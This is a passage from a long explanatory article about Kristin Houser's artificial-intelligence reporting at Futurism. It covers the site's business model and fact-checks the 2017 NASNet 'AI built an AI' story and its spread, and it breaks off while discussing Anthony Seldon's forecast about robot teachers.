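# Kristin Houser's reporting on artificial intelligence at Futurism, 2017 to 2020

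## Houser, Futurism and the articles that can be traced to her

Kristin Houser is a journalist and editor who covers science and technology. In the late 2010s she worked for Futurism, a news site about emerging technology, and she later became managing editor at the online publications Freethink and Big Think. Her articles for Futurism include two from 2017 about artificial intelligence (AI). One was about a computer vision system that Google's software had designed, and the other was about whether robots could replace teachers. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, republished both on its website.

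A few terms recur in coverage of this kind. Machine learning lets software improve at a task without anyone writing out every rule. The American Library Association's *Artificial Intelligence* explains it as the processing of large amounts of training data to recognise patterns. A neural network is a machine learning model made of layers of simple connected units, and training sets the strength of the connections. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though definitions vary, as Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (2025) points out. Automation is the transfer of tasks, or whole jobs, from people to machines or software.

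### Her jobs and their dates

Sources differ on Houser's title at Futurism. Freethink's *Kristin Houser*, a short biography, describes her as a former "staff writer for Futurism", and Big Think's *Kristin Houser* uses the same words. Jacobs (2018), an education blogger, called her "senior editor of Futurism" in a post of 9 January 2018. The World Economic Forum's page for her articles lists her as "writer/editor and content manager", with no employer or date. These titles need not conflict, since people at small sites often write and edit, and titles change. "Staff writer" is the safest choice because her later employers use it, but Jacobs was writing while Houser worked at Futurism and may well have had the title right for that winter.

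The World Economic Forum's *Why robots could replace teachers as soon as 2027* (2017) is a December reprint of an article Houser wrote for Futurism. It opens with a prediction made that September, so the original must have appeared in the autumn. Houser was therefore writing for Futurism by the end of 2017 at the latest, and she may have started well before.

The date Houser left Futurism also has to be inferred. An older version of Freethink's *Kristin Houser*, from when she was a staff writer there, lists only two stories. One, *Stimulating monkeys' brains snaps them out of unconsciousness*, covers a "newly published" study of macaques in *Neuron*. Medical Xpress' *Researchers stimulate areas vital to consciousness in monkeys' brains* (2020) carried the publisher's announcement of that study on 12 February 2020, so Houser was probably writing for Freethink by about mid-February. She could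 have left Futurism earlier, or written for both sites for a while.

She rose from staff writer to managing editor at Freethink, and is or was also managing editor of Big Think. Between them, the biographies list Business Insider, NBC News, RealClearDefense and the World Economic Forum as outlets that published her work. They also mention that Stephen Colbert once discussed one of her pieces on *The Late Show*, but don't identify it.

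### The company behind the site

Alex Klokus founded Futurism with a partner, usually named as Jordan Lejuwaan. However, the Entrepreneurial Institute at NYU, Klokus's old university, names Daniel Sutera as the co-founder in *NYU Entrepreneurs Steal the Show on Forbes 30 Under 30* (2017). Accounts also differ on the founding year. Some put the launch in 2017, but Hebert (2021), in *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University*, dates it to 2014 and traces the site back to a science page on Reddit. The earlier date fits better, because the NYU item appeared in the second week of January 2017 and already credited Futurism with a large audience.

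That audience came to more than three million unique visitors and 140 million video views a month. That is nearly 50 views per visitor, so most of the viewing probably took place on Facebook and other platforms, where people can watch a publisher's video without opening its site.

The mandate Klokus wrote for the company, later quoted in Futurism's *Special Announcement*, was "to increase the rate of human adaptability towards the future". The company published news to that end. This is an unusual goal for a newsroom, since it implies that the direction of technology is more or less given and that readers should adjust to it.

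Part of Futurism's money came from native advertising, advertising in the form of ordinary articles or videos, for clients including Nokia. The company also worked with the office of Dubai's prime minister on an Arabic edition, and with the White House on events. In 2017 it began selling the Gravity Blanket, a weighted blanket for people with insomnia or anxiety. According to Digiday's *After selling $15 million of gravity blankets (really)*, Futurism sold 65,000 of them and then set up an eight-person team to develop more products.

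The product team looked at which articles and Facebook videos had done best, used the data to develop product ideas, and tested those ideas on loyal readers. When a product was ready, the editorial team usually helped introduce it with a written announcement and some video. Mike Grillo, who ran the product business, told Digiday that the company was "trying to establish meaningful separation between product and editorial". The links between the two teams suggest that the company had not fully achieved this aim. None of this evidence concerns a particular article by Houser.

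Futurism turned its Gravity blanket business into a separate unit in 2018. Its largest source of revenue after that was its brand studio, where about a dozen people made content for advertisers, according to Digiday's *Gravity blanket seller Futurism acquired by Singularity University*. Another arm produced documentaries and scripted series.

### George Takei's Facebook pages

In this period Facebook was showing publishers' posts to fewer people, and some publishers responded by paying celebrities to share their links. Digiday's *Facebook-thirsty publishers turn to celebrities to worm into the news feed* described this practice, with the *Star Trek* actor George Takei as its main example. Takei had 9.8 million Facebook followers. In one week he shared a dozen stories from the news site Mic and nearly 20 from the publisher Knowable.

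In November 2017 a man accused Takei of sexually assaulting him in 1981. Takei denied it, and the accuser later changed his account. Within days of the accusation, Mic's *George Takei's Facebook empire strains under sexual harassment allegations* reported that at least six publishers, including Mic and Futurism, had ended "paid promotion partnerships" involving Takei's pages. Jolene Creighton, Futurism's editor-in-chief, confirmed that the site had dropped him and his distribution channels.

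Grillo, then chief operating officer, gave a narrower account in iMediaEthics' *Mic, Slate & Others Paid George Takei for Facebook, Social Media Shares*. He said Futurism had been working with an outside agency for a little over a month. Futurism sent the agency videos that were already performing well, and the agency found a prominent Facebook page to share them. Takei had shared one post, according to Grillo. He said Futurism paid nobody, and money was involved only if a shared post earned advertising revenue on Facebook.

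The two versions differ little, because a share of the advertising revenue is still a reward for promotion. Grillo's claim of a single post is harder to accept as stated, because Mic found that Takei's page had shared something from Explorist, a Futurism brand, in the 12 hours before noon on the day of its report. Perhaps Grillo was counting only posts under the Futurism name. Mic also had an interest in the story, since it had used the same kind of network, and it had to correct the figures it first gave for its own payments. "Paid promotion" seems a fair name for the arrangement, if one adds that Futurism's part in it was recent and apparently small. Grillo spoke only of videos, and nothing connects Houser to the deal.

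### Two sales

On 14 March 2019 Singularity University (2019) announced that it had bought Futurism, which it said had 10 million readers. The sale did not include the blanket business. The buyer is a company rather than a university, and sells training, events and advice about fast-moving technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it, and Google is among its backers. Its chief executive, Rob Nail, told Digiday that its members might help Futurism's staff with articles or write opinion pieces themselves.

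A news site that covers Google and AI has an obvious conflict of interest under such an owner. In their announcement to readers, Futurism's managers promised to remain independent and to disclose even the appearance of a conflict. The new ownership cannot explain Houser's two AI articles of 2017, which came out more than a year before the sale. However, the sympathy between the companies predates the sale. Klokus attended a Singularity University executive programme in July 2015 and took part in its New York chapter.

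Recurrent Ventures, the owner of *Popular Science*, bought Futurism on 26 July 2021, the site's second sale. James Del, Futurism's publisher, said in The Daily Beast's *Futurism Bought by VC-Backed Firm Recurrent Ventures* that he and his colleagues had started looking for a new owner once Singularity University's business model changed. Houser was at Freethink by the time of the sale.

### Why a site like this publishes many quick posts

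Futurism published both long features, with interviews and several sources, and short news items of a few hundred words. Each news item summarised one announcement, paper or report and linked to it.

Web advertising earns very little per reader. Nieman Lab's *From pageviews to t-shirts* (2017) equated "single-digit millions" of dollars in merchandise sales with the advertising income from hundreds of millions of page views, or roughly one cent a view. The author sold merchandise in partnership with media brands and so had a reason to make advertising look weak, but the order of magnitude is useful. At that rate, Futurism would have needed about 1.5 billion page views for its advertising income to match its blanket sales.

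If a writer can finish ten short items in the time one feature takes, and each view earns a cent, the feature needs ten times as many readers as the average item to earn as much as all ten. Nobody can reliably predict which stories people will share, and a few stories attract most of the readers. Ten items give the writer ten chances at a hit, and the ones that fail took little time to write.

At least some of this applies to Futurism. The company sold advertising and products, and its product team used data on the most popular posts. Its managers wrote in 2019 that they had "steered away from reliance on social media platforms for an audience" during the previous year, which implies that they had relied on them until then. Houser's two AI articles date from before the change. Futurism's archive also suggests a large output. A list of headlines from 2017 is on page 1,157, counting back from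 the newest. At five or more headlines a page, Futurism published well more than 5,000 later posts over an unknown number of years.

It is an inference that these incentives shaped what an individual writer chose to cover or how fast she worked. Klokus and Grillo mentioned no quota of posts to Digiday, and display advertising was not the largest source of revenue by 2019. Michael Rothman, the head of a site for parents, had made the general point in AdExchanger's *Fatherly CEO On How To Raise A New Kind Of Publisher*: platforms no longer supplied readers fast enough for a publisher to support itself on automatically sold advertising alone. But a brand studio still needs an audience to offer its clients, and a blanket seller needs customers, so the pressure to reach many people would have remained even if the income from each page view mattered less. The teachers article weakens the inference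 somewhat, since it was a feature and Futurism interviewed at least one university researcher for it.

### Which articles are hers

An article counts as Houser's only if someone names her as its writer. The clearest evidence is a byline on the original, but a partner's reprint under her name is also enough, as is a paper or blog that cites the article and names her as the author.

The most useful record is the author page at the World Economic Forum, which lists four reprints. Two are the AI articles. Another presents the mobile phone as the biggest recent breakthrough in healthcare, and the last lists ten things that children born in 2018 will probably never experience. Jacobs also credited Houser with the teachers article when quoting it within weeks of the reprint.

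Houser certainly wrote more than these four articles. Her biographies mention other outlets that carried her work, and four articles would be very few for a staff writer who stayed for about two years. The Forum's editors picked these four for the Forum's readers, so the selection may well lean towards big social questions and away from routine stories about gadgets and rocket launches.

Houser's other Futurism articles are hard to identify because many surviving copies of the site's articles have no byline, and its archive lists give only a headline and a one-line summary. A missing byline doesn't show whether she wrote an article. The surviving copy of the Freethink story about the monkeys has no byline, for example, but Freethink lists it among her work. Without similar evidence linking it to Houser, an unsigned Futurism article is evidence only about the outlet, and it would be unfair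 to credit or blame her for it.

A signed news report is not a statement of its writer's opinion. The teachers article begins with "Robots will replace teachers by 2027", which sounds like Houser's own forecast, but the next sentence attributes the claim to Anthony Seldon, a British education expert, and calls it bold. A reporter can reasonably be held responsible for the framing, which includes what to put first, what to compare the news to and what to leave out. Editors share that responsibility at most publications, where they often write the headline and may rework the opening.

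## How a short Futurism news item was made

A short Futurism news item started from a press release, a company's blog post, a scientific paper or a story at another outlet. Under the headline was a deck, or one-line summary. The text came in two or three blocks, each with a subhead in capitals that was often a joke. The first block described a problem and then gave the news. The rest gave details and a quotation copied from the source, and ended with a line about where the technology might lead.

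The item ended with two links. "READ MORE" led to the source, with the publisher's name in brackets. "More on" led to an older, related Futurism post, which gave readers a reason to stay on the site and see more advertising.

Two items from September 2018 follow this pattern closely. Neither surviving copy has a byline, so one person, possibly Houser, could have written both. But every item on three of Futurism's archive pages from 2017 and 2018 has the same kind of headline and deck, so at least that part of the format was the site's house style.

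### The care robots and their press release

Futurism's *Culturally Sensitive Robots Are Here to Care for the Elderly* is about 380 words long. Its main source was Örebro University's press release *Culturally competent robots*. The Swedish university was one of nine partners in CARESSES, a project to design robots that assist older people and adapt to their culture. The news was that the robots would be tested in retirement homes in England and Japan.

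Futurism kept the trials, the names of the two funders and two quotations from Alessandro Saffiotti, a professor of computer science at Örebro. The quotations match the release word for word and make up nearly a fifth of the item, but Futurism reversed their order. In the release, Saffiotti begins by saying that robots are already in schools, hospitals and homes, and that people will accept them more easily if they are "culturally competent". Futurism put this quotation second, to lead into its closing line that such robots could be "cropping up everywhere" if the tests go well. That is a guess, because a trial of whether people in retirement homes feel comfortable provides little evidence about schools. But Saffiotti had more or less invited it, and the university expected the software to work in all types of robot.

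The writer also went beyond the release, identifying the robot as Pepper, a model from the Japanese company SoftBank, and taking two examples from the project's website. The robot would know not to suggest steak to a practising Hindu, and would know how an elderly Japanese woman might like to celebrate the festival of Setsubun. These examples help a lot because the release has no example of the robot treating two people differently.

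Futurism also added the opening, about the cost of caregivers for a growing elderly population. The only economic argument in the release is Saffiotti's statement that companies should want to sell robots to people of different cultural backgrounds. Futurism named the robot on trial but left out this argument and the list of project partners, which includes SoftBank Robotics Europe.

The item is more sceptical than its source in two places. The university presented the robots as a world first, and Futurism changed this to "what they say are the world's first", attributing the claim to the researchers. The writer also pointed out that the researchers don't explain how the robot will know a person's cultural background, and guessed that someone would enter it beforehand. The release indeed doesn't explain this, and the question matters because a robot that a nurse has told about a resident's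 habits is very different from one that guesses from a face or an accent. An email to Saffiotti might have settled this, but the item contains no sign of an interview.

The most serious cut was Saffiotti's explanation of "culture", which he defines by membership of an ethnic group before adding that robots must also adapt to each individual's preferences. Without this passage, a reader can't tell whether the robot would treat all elderly Japanese women alike. Futurism also dropped his remark that today's robots are not neutral, since they "unintentionally reflect the culture of the humans who build and program them". If he is right, every robot already has a culture of some kind, but Futurism's version makes culture look like an extra feature of one new machine.

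The Futurism item also left out the budget of 2.5 million euros and the end date, February 2020. The missing date makes the headline more misleading, because Futurism wrote there that the robots "are here" when the project had well over a year to run. The university called them "the future in elderly care" in its own title, which Futurism printed in the link at the bottom.

### Smokers at the petrol station

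The other item is shorter and has more jokes. Its headline is "This AI Stops People From Lighting up Cigarettes at the Gas Pump", and its subheads are DUH, EDGE CASE and SMART. Futurism took the news from a Microsoft blog post about a pilot project at two Shell stations, one in Thailand and one in Singapore.

EDGE CASE is a pun on edge computing, which means processing data near the device that collects it instead of in a distant data centre. In the quotation Futurism took from the post, Daniel Jeavons, Shell's general manager for data science, explains why this is needed. A station has perhaps six cameras, which together capture about 200 megabytes a second. At that rate a station would produce about 17 terabytes a day, far too much to upload, so a computer at the station sorts through the footage and sends only suspicious frames to the cloud. Futurism's clear, brief explanation of this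 is the most informative part of the item.

Microsoft's *AI fuels the transformation of Shell's global energy business*, a short version of the company's story, describes the remaining steps. Larger models in the cloud identify that a man is smoking, and an alert appears on a dashboard at the station. The manager can then shut down the pump, but the AI itself does not stop anyone. Futurism's deck correctly describes the AI as alerting staff to unsafe behaviour, but many people who see a link on Facebook or in a list will read only the headline.

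According to Microsoft, the software can also learn to look for reckless driving, improper fuelling and theft. Futurism mentioned unsafe behaviour, particularly smoking, but not theft. Readers might well feel differently about a system that watches every customer for signs of stealing than about one that prevents fires.

Futurism gave no figure for how often the system catches smokers or raises a false alarm, and quoted nobody outside the two companies, one of which sells the technology to the other. Even the smoker in Microsoft's short version is imaginary, since Microsoft opens it by asking the reader to picture him. Futurism attributed the central claim to the companies but closed by telling readers that "we're all for it" if the AI can prevent an explosion, an enthusiasm that little in the item justified.

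### The same methods at other outlets

Other outlets also built AI stories on a single source, with the same risks. On 30 June 2018, an AI system called BioMind competed against doctors in Beijing in two rounds, one on diagnosing brain tumours and one on predicting whether a haematoma, a pool of leaked blood, would grow. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave the score as 2:0 in *AI beats human doctors in neuroimaging recognition contest* (2018). Two days later, The Next Web's *Chinese AI beats 15 doctors in tumor diagnosis competition* (2018) credited Xinhua but reported a win "by a margin of two to one", which is impossible in a contest with only two rounds.

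The mistake is small and didn't change who won, but it got into the story during a rewrite that was supposed to add nothing. A writer with only one source has no other account to check the copy against. The Next Web also put the system's accuracy on tumours at 87 percent, against 66 percent for the doctors, and wrote that it had "wiped the floor" with them.

The Los Angeles Times' longer report, *China plans to dominate AI, with a vanguard of robotic doctors* (2018), made the contest part of a story about Chinese industrial policy and American fears of it. The newspaper also explained that BioMind had learned from tens of thousands of medical images collected over a decade. It counted 25 doctors, not 15. Perhaps 15 of them took part in only one of the rounds.

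Futurism's headline style was common too. Gizmodo published "This AI Knows Who You Are by the Way You Walk" in May 2018, and that autumn Futorism ran "Tread Lightly: This AI Can Identify You by Monitoring Your Footsteps". "This AI" is short and makes readers curious, but it can make a laboratory result sound like a finished product. Gizmodo's article was more careful than its headline and said the system could "theoretically" replace fingerprinting and retinal scanners at security checkpoints.

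### What the AI headlines were about

Two pages of Futurism's archive from autumn 2018 give a rough idea of which AI stories the site chose. Judging by the events in the headlines, page 1100 dates from around late September and page 1082 from around mid-November. Each page lists 20 items. Across both pages, seven items are labeled Artificial Intelligence and two are labeled Robotics. Another seven are about AI or robots but have labels such as Google, Medical and Off-World, so counting by label alone would miss almost half of the coverage. The table sorts all 16 by the main subject of the headline and deck.

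| Subject | Items | What they were about |
|---|---|---|
| Useful devices | 9 | Care robots; the petrol-station system; robots that weave fibreglass; a caterpillar-like robot that delivers drugs inside the body; self-driving grocery deliveries; robots for the Moon; robot landers on an asteroid; robots for factories in space; AI for studying stars |
| Surveillance | 2 | Identifying people by their footsteps; Amazon's accent detection |
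| Creative work | 2 | A musician's songwriting AI; Google's song lyrics |
| Policy | 2 | An AI course for members of the US Congress; dubbing software that worried lawmakers |
| Jobs | 1 | Robots in hotels and restaurants |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The petrol-station item would count as surveillance if the table classified stories by what the system does instead of how Futurism presented it. Synthesia's dubbing software could go in a separate category for deception, since the concern was that it would make fake videos easier to produce. Useful devices would stay in first place with either change. Four of the nine device stories are about space, which was one of Futurism's main subjects.

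Only about a quarter of the 16 headlines and decks contain a warning. The item on hotel jobs is the only one about work, and its deck makes light of the subject: "Human bellhops: uh hello?" The picture caption is more serious and mentions that unions were demanding protection for staff. The deck of the item on Amazon's accent detection mentions only "all sorts of red flags", while the caption explains that privacy experts feared governments would use the technology to violate civil rights. A reader skimming the headlines and decks would have picked up the mood of these stories but not learned who was objecting or why.

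Frank Chen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had a gloomier impression of the press in the same season. *Humanity + AI* (Chen, 2019), the written version of a November 2018 talk, described two broad kinds of front-page headline about machine learning. One predicted mass unemployment, and the other was about Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Futurism's two archive pages have no Skynet headlines and one unemployment headline, "Robots Are Coming for Service Jobs", which is almost word for word the example Chen gave.

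Chen was giving an impression, not a count, and an investor in technology has reasons to find the coverage too dark. He was also talking about front pages, where editors put their most dramatic stories, while an archive lists everything. An earlier Futurism page, page 1157 from late 2017, fits his description better. Only two of its 20 items are about AI or automation, while four carry the label Tesla. One of the two, headlined "McKinsey Finds Automation Could Eradicate a Third of America's Workforce by 2030", covers the same forecast from the consulting firm McKinsey that Chen complained about. Sixty headlines are too few to show whether Futurism's coverage became lighter between the two years.

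### Short items by Houser

Houser wrote short items about AI for Futurism in 2018 and 2019, but copies without a byline don't show which ones are hers. Others covered the subject for the site too, including Dan Robitzki, who wrote about AI in Hollywood in 2018. Some of the other outlets listed in her Freethink biography may have signed copies of her items. Her World Economic Forum author page has four reprints, and the only summary that mentions 2018 is for a list of things that children born that year will never experience.

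The World Economic Forum lists nine more articles under Houser's name on a longer version of that page, two of them about AI or automation. Neither summary has a date, but an article higher up the list is about Germany's electricity on "Sunday 30th April", which fits 2017. If the list runs from newest to oldest, both pieces are from about that spring or earlier. The Forum describes Houser as a content manager as well as a writer, so she may have supplied some of these articles without writing them.

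One of the two is about researchers exploring whether AI can compose music, a subject Futurism was still covering in autumn 2018. The other is about a Chinese factory that replaced 90% of its workers with machines. According to the summary, productivity then rose by 250% and defects fell by 80%. The summary doesn't cover what happened to the workers.

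## The 2017 report that Google's AI had built a better AI

Dom Galeon and Kristin Houser wrote "Google's Artificial Intelligence Built an AI That Outperforms Any Made by Humans" for Futurism in December 2017. It was out by 2 December, when a Lifeboat Foundation blog post, *Google's Artificial Intelligence Built an AI That Outperforms Any Made* (2017), reproduced its deck and opening and linked to it. They share the byline, so any given sentence may be Galeon's. At about 700 words, the article is nearly twice as long as the care-robot item, but it is put together in much the same way.

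### How the search worked

An engineer building a neural network has to choose its architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017), of Google's AI research team Google Brain, estimated that a typical ten-layer network has about ten billion possible designs. Their post introduced AutoML, a project to automate this choice.

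Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, then extended the method to larger collections of images. A small network, the controller, generated designs for other networks, which the researchers called children. The search repeated four steps:

1. The controller made a series of choices that together specified a child network.
2. The child trained on a set of small photographs, going through them 20 times.
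3. The software tested the child on 5,000 photographs held back from training.
4. The child's accuracy trained the controller. If a child beat the running average of earlier scores, the choices behind it became more likely in later designs. If it fell short, they became less likely.

The controller designed two small modules, called cells, rather than a whole network. One cell keeps the height and width of its input, and the other halves them. Each cell has five blocks, and each block requires five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. A complete design therefore consists of 50 choices.

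Zoph and colleagues decided the rest themselves. They chose the 13 operations the search could use, all common in earlier research, and the two ways it could combine results. They also fixed the number of blocks and the pattern for stacking cells into a full network. After the search, they set how many times to repeat the cells and how wide to make the layers. They also devised a training technique that randomly switches off paths through the network, increasingly often as training goes on, and found that it significantly improved final accuracy.

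Searching directly on a large collection of images would have taken months, so the team used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories. The search still trained 20,000 child networks, with 450 graphics processors (GPUs) running at once for about four days. That is 1,800 GPU-days, or nearly five years on a single GPU. *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a rival search method, lists the same figure. A footnote in the paper by Zoph and colleagues mistakenly gives the total in GPU-hours, which makes it look 24 times smaller than it was. The researchers then trained the 250 best designs for longer to find the winner.

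The researchers also compared the controller with a program that picked designs at random from the same menu, to see how much the controller had contributed. Given equal computing, the controller's best design beat the best random one by a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. That is a real advantage, since records in the field often move by less. But the random design came close enough to suggest that much of the quality came from the menu and the stacking pattern, which people had designed.

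### What NASNet scored

The researchers built networks from the winning cells and named them NASNet. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) announced the main results on Google's research blog on 2 November, in *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*.

| Test | NASNet | Best earlier published result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, largest version | 82.7% | 81.5% | 1.2 points |
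| ImageNet, mobile version | 74.0% | 70.9% | 3.1 points |
| COCO object detection | 43.1% | 39.1% | 4.0 points |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million for training. The score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test photographs for which the network's top-ranked category is correct. The mobile version, designed to run on a phone, needs 564 million multiply-add operations per image, compared with 23.8 billion for the largest version.

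COCO is a harder test, in which a system must draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The score is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct. It usually falls as the system includes lower-confidence detections, so mAP averages it over that whole range and then over all object categories. A score of 43.1% does not mean that the system finds 43.1% of the objects.

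For the COCO test, NASNet supplied only the part of the system that extracts features from an image. The researchers plugged it into Faster R-CNN, a detection system that people had designed. The combination scored 40.7% with images of 800 by 800 pixels and reached 43.1% only with images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. The earlier record of 39.1% came from images whose shorter side was 800 pixels, so a good part of the four-point gain may come from larger images rather than the machine-designed cells.

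### The article against its sources

The headline doesn't mention images, so a reader could think Google had built the best AI of any kind. The deck specifies a computer vision system but includes the claim that it "vastly outperforms" the state of the art. On ImageNet, the system gave 12 more correct answers per thousand than the best published design.

Even for image recognition, "any made by humans" was wrong. In the revised paper's results table, SENet, a network designed by people, ties with NASNet at 82.7%, or 96.2% if any of the network's first five choices counts. Google also disclosed the tie in its blog post, in a sentence describing NASNet as 1.2% better than all published results and "on par with the best unpublished result". Galeon and Houser used only the first half of that sentence.

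The SENet paper was only a preprint, meaning that its authors had put it online themselves, but so was the NASNet paper, as Google's own reference list shows. The headline therefore can't be defended by dismissing SENet as unpublished. The NASNet researchers deserve some of the blame, because they still conclude in their revised paper that their model's accuracy "exceeds all human-designed models", which their own table contradicts.

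The clearest error is the statement that NASNet is "also 4 percent more efficient, with a 43.1 percent mean Average Precision". Google had written that 43.1% was 4% better than the previous published result, but this was a gain in accuracy at detecting objects, not in efficiency, which is about how much computing a result takes. The article missed a large efficiency gain that Google did report. NASNet matched SENet's accuracy with 44% fewer operations per image, which the blog post rounded to half.

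Futurism had handled the same figures better in October. Its item on AutoML that month, which ScienceAlert republished, correctly compared 43 percent with 39 percent for the human-built system. However, its second sentence also called Google's software "more efficient", and the phrase in the December article may have come from there.

Galeon and Houser also wrote that NASNet's task was to recognise objects "in a video in real-time". Google's post doesn't mention video, and both benchmarks use still images. The researchers' detection table gives accuracy but no speeds, and the search had rewarded only accuracy. The record-setting version would be poorly suited to live video, since it worked on images with about 13 times as many pixels as those used for the figure of 23.8 billion operations. The mobile version might have been fast enough, but it scored only 29.6% on COCO. Speed matters to the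 article's next argument, that NASNet could make self-driving cars safer by recognising objects faster.

The term "child" came from Google. The Independent's report on NASNet quoted the company's description, from May, of a controller that proposes a "child" model. In the research, a child is any one of 20,000 candidates, nearly all of them failures. Houser's article has AutoML evaluating a single child, NASNet, and improving it thousands of times. Each child was actually a separate attempt, and the controller improved from round to round. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* had described the software better in the spring, saying that it automates "one of the trickiest parts of the job" of designing machine learning systems.

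The article correctly reports the ImageNet score, the mobile gain, the use of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and Google's release of NASNet for anyone to use. But its claim that such systems might help visually impaired people "regain sight" is overstated, since software that names objects can describe a room to a blind person but can't restore vision.

### The closing passage on risks

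In the last third of the article, Galeon and Houser raise dangers that Google had not mentioned in its post. They ask what would stop AutoML from passing unwanted biases to the systems it builds, and whether it might produce them faster than society can adapt. They suggest that NASNet could soon be used in automated surveillance, perhaps before regulations are in place.

The surveillance point is a good one, and Feldman (2017), in *Googles Automated AI Tool Surpasses Human Experts*, also listed security monitoring among the likely uses. The question about bias is weaker because it depends on too literal a reading of "parent". The controller received accuracy scores, not photographs, and passed on a network design, so a prejudice in the finished network would come mainly from the images and labels that people had chosen for its training. A search that rewards only average accuracy could still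 favour designs that do badly on rare cases, but that problem is different from inherited bias.

The article then says that "thankfully, world leaders are working fast" to prevent a dystopian future. Its examples are the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Facebook and Apple; ethical standards proposed by the engineering association IEEE; a new ethics group at DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company; and government work on rules for uses such as autonomous weapons. Most of these are voluntary efforts by the industry or the profession. As the article describes them, none would stop police or shops from using NASNet to watch people. The article ends by predicting that AI's benefits should far outweigh its pitfalls as long as humans control its overall direction.

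This passage softens the headline's tone but doesn't correct its claim. The worries depend on the same exaggeration, that AutoML makes AI systems independently, and the passage gives no evidence for its reassurance. A sentence on SENet or on how much of the design people had fixed in advance would have balanced the story better, as would a comment from a researcher outside Google.

### How the story spread

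ScienceAlert, a science news site, republished the article with credit to Futurism. Its new headline added the words "Its Own", which made the software sound more independent. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's AI Built Its Own AI That Outperforms Any Made* (2017) copied that headline on 4 December. ScienceAlert changed little else and kept the efficiency error and the video claim. The World Economic Forum also reprinted the article, using Futurism's subheading, with "vastly outperforms", as the summary.

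Outlets that retold the story in their own words added new mistakes. My TechDecisions, which credited Futurism, mistook the test datasets for rival systems. Alphr's *Google's AI builds its own AI child* repeated the 4% efficiency gain but described it as a gain over "man-made devices", and joked about the downfall of humanity before explaining that NASNet only recognises images. The Week's *Google artificial intelligence creates its own AI 'child'* relied on Alphr and reported that NASNet identifies objects in photographs and videos, "the search engine giant says", although Google's announcement had not made the claim about videos. An industry analyst also repeated the video claim in a BigDATAwire (2017) report on 4 December.

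Antimedia's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Built Its Own AI That Outperforms Any Made by Humans* made the largest change, wrongly describing the project as "an early example of recursively self-improving AI" and AutoML as a "seed AI". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one again. On 12 December cabe, a writer on the engineering site element14, also wrongly described AutoML as building superior versions of itself. NASNet sorts pictures and can't design networks, and no part of it went back into the controller. The controller did get better at its task through training, but so does every machine learning system.

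Galeon and Houser didn't use either term, and it would be unfair to blame them for Antimedia's wording, though their phrase "the AI that can build AI" made it easy to go further. Others had also exaggerated AutoML before them. IBTimes UK's *Google's AI clones itself and is smarter and more powerful* was about the results that Futurism covered in October.

Reporters could describe the result accurately from the same blog post. Feldman, writing for the supercomputing site TOP500 on 4 December, included both the tie with SENet and the smaller amount of computation required, though he mistakenly called the two datasets neural networks. Tech Monitor also mentioned the tie. The Independent quoted the COCO result in Google's own words, but opened by saying that the "child" outperformed every other human-built system like it.

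### Later searches

Galeon and Houser predicted that AutoML could open machine learning to non-experts, and Google soon marketed it that way. In January 2018, Google announced a service for businesses in *Cloud AutoML*, starting with an image-recognition product. The announcement listed the NASNet paper among its references.

Researchers also changed the goals of the searches. *MnasNet* (Tan, 2018) described Google's search for networks that were small and fast enough for mobile devices as well as accurate. *SNAS* kept the 2017 approach of searching on CIFAR-10 and moving the result to ImageNet, but treated the search's computing time as a result to report alongside accuracy. By that standard, the 1,800 GPU-days spent on NASNet were a weakness, and the Futurism article hadn't mentioned them.

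The reliance on parts designed by people also drew criticism. An article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers explained that such programs combined ready-made circuits designed by people, so engineers' imaginations and biases still limited the output. To address this, Quoc Le, one of the four researchers behind NASNet, worked on AutoML-Zero, which was meant to develop AI programs with almost no human input.

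Newer systems use a language model instead of a fixed list of operations. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* described AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025. A person supplies a problem, a first solution and the criteria for judging it. The model proposes hundreds or thousands of changes, and a separate program scores them and keeps the best. People still set the goal, as they did in 2017, but the system can alter the algorithm itself instead of choosing among 13 operations. In 2026 AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. The phrase "AI that can build AI" fits this work far better than it fit NASNet.

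## Robot teachers, lost jobs and the warnings of Musk and Hawking

Houser shared the byline on the Google article, but Futurism's list of education stories credits the feature about robot teachers to her alone. The feature's original headline was "The Solution to Our Education Crisis Might be AI", which eduonlinehub kept when it reposted the opening on 13 December 2017. The World Economic Forum's reprint was headlined "Why robots could replace teachers as soon as 2027".

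Futurism's headline is about a possible remedy for a lack of good schooling, and "might" is a fair word for it. The Forum's headline is about teachers losing their jobs by a date that only Anthony Seldon defends in the article. The date comes from Houser's first sentence, but most of the rest is about AI that helps teachers.

### What Seldon predicted

Seldon was vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham and a former head of Wellington College, a private school. Houser reduces his forecast to "Robots will replace teachers by 2027" and doesn't quote him. The wording is blunt, but so is the title of his own university's *Robots will replace teachers in the next ten years, Vice-Chancellor reveals* (2017). The year 2027 is ten years after he spoke.

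Below its headline, the university said teachers would become "overseers" who would monitor each pupil's progress, lead non-academic activities and provide pastoral support. Tes' *Machines will replace teachers within 10 years* described a humbler role, close to a classroom assistant's. Teachers would set up equipment, help when necessary and keep order, while machines imparted all the knowledge. Asked whether machines would also take over inspiring children, Seldon said he thought they would, but that he was "desperately sad about this".

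International Business Times UK's *'Extraordinarily inspirational' robots will replace teachers in 10 years* opened with a milder forecast than Houser's, that robots would probably "begin replacing" teachers in ten years. A change that begins in 2027 could take decades to finish. Seldon said he was "expecting this to happen in the next 10 years", which is closer to Houser's version.

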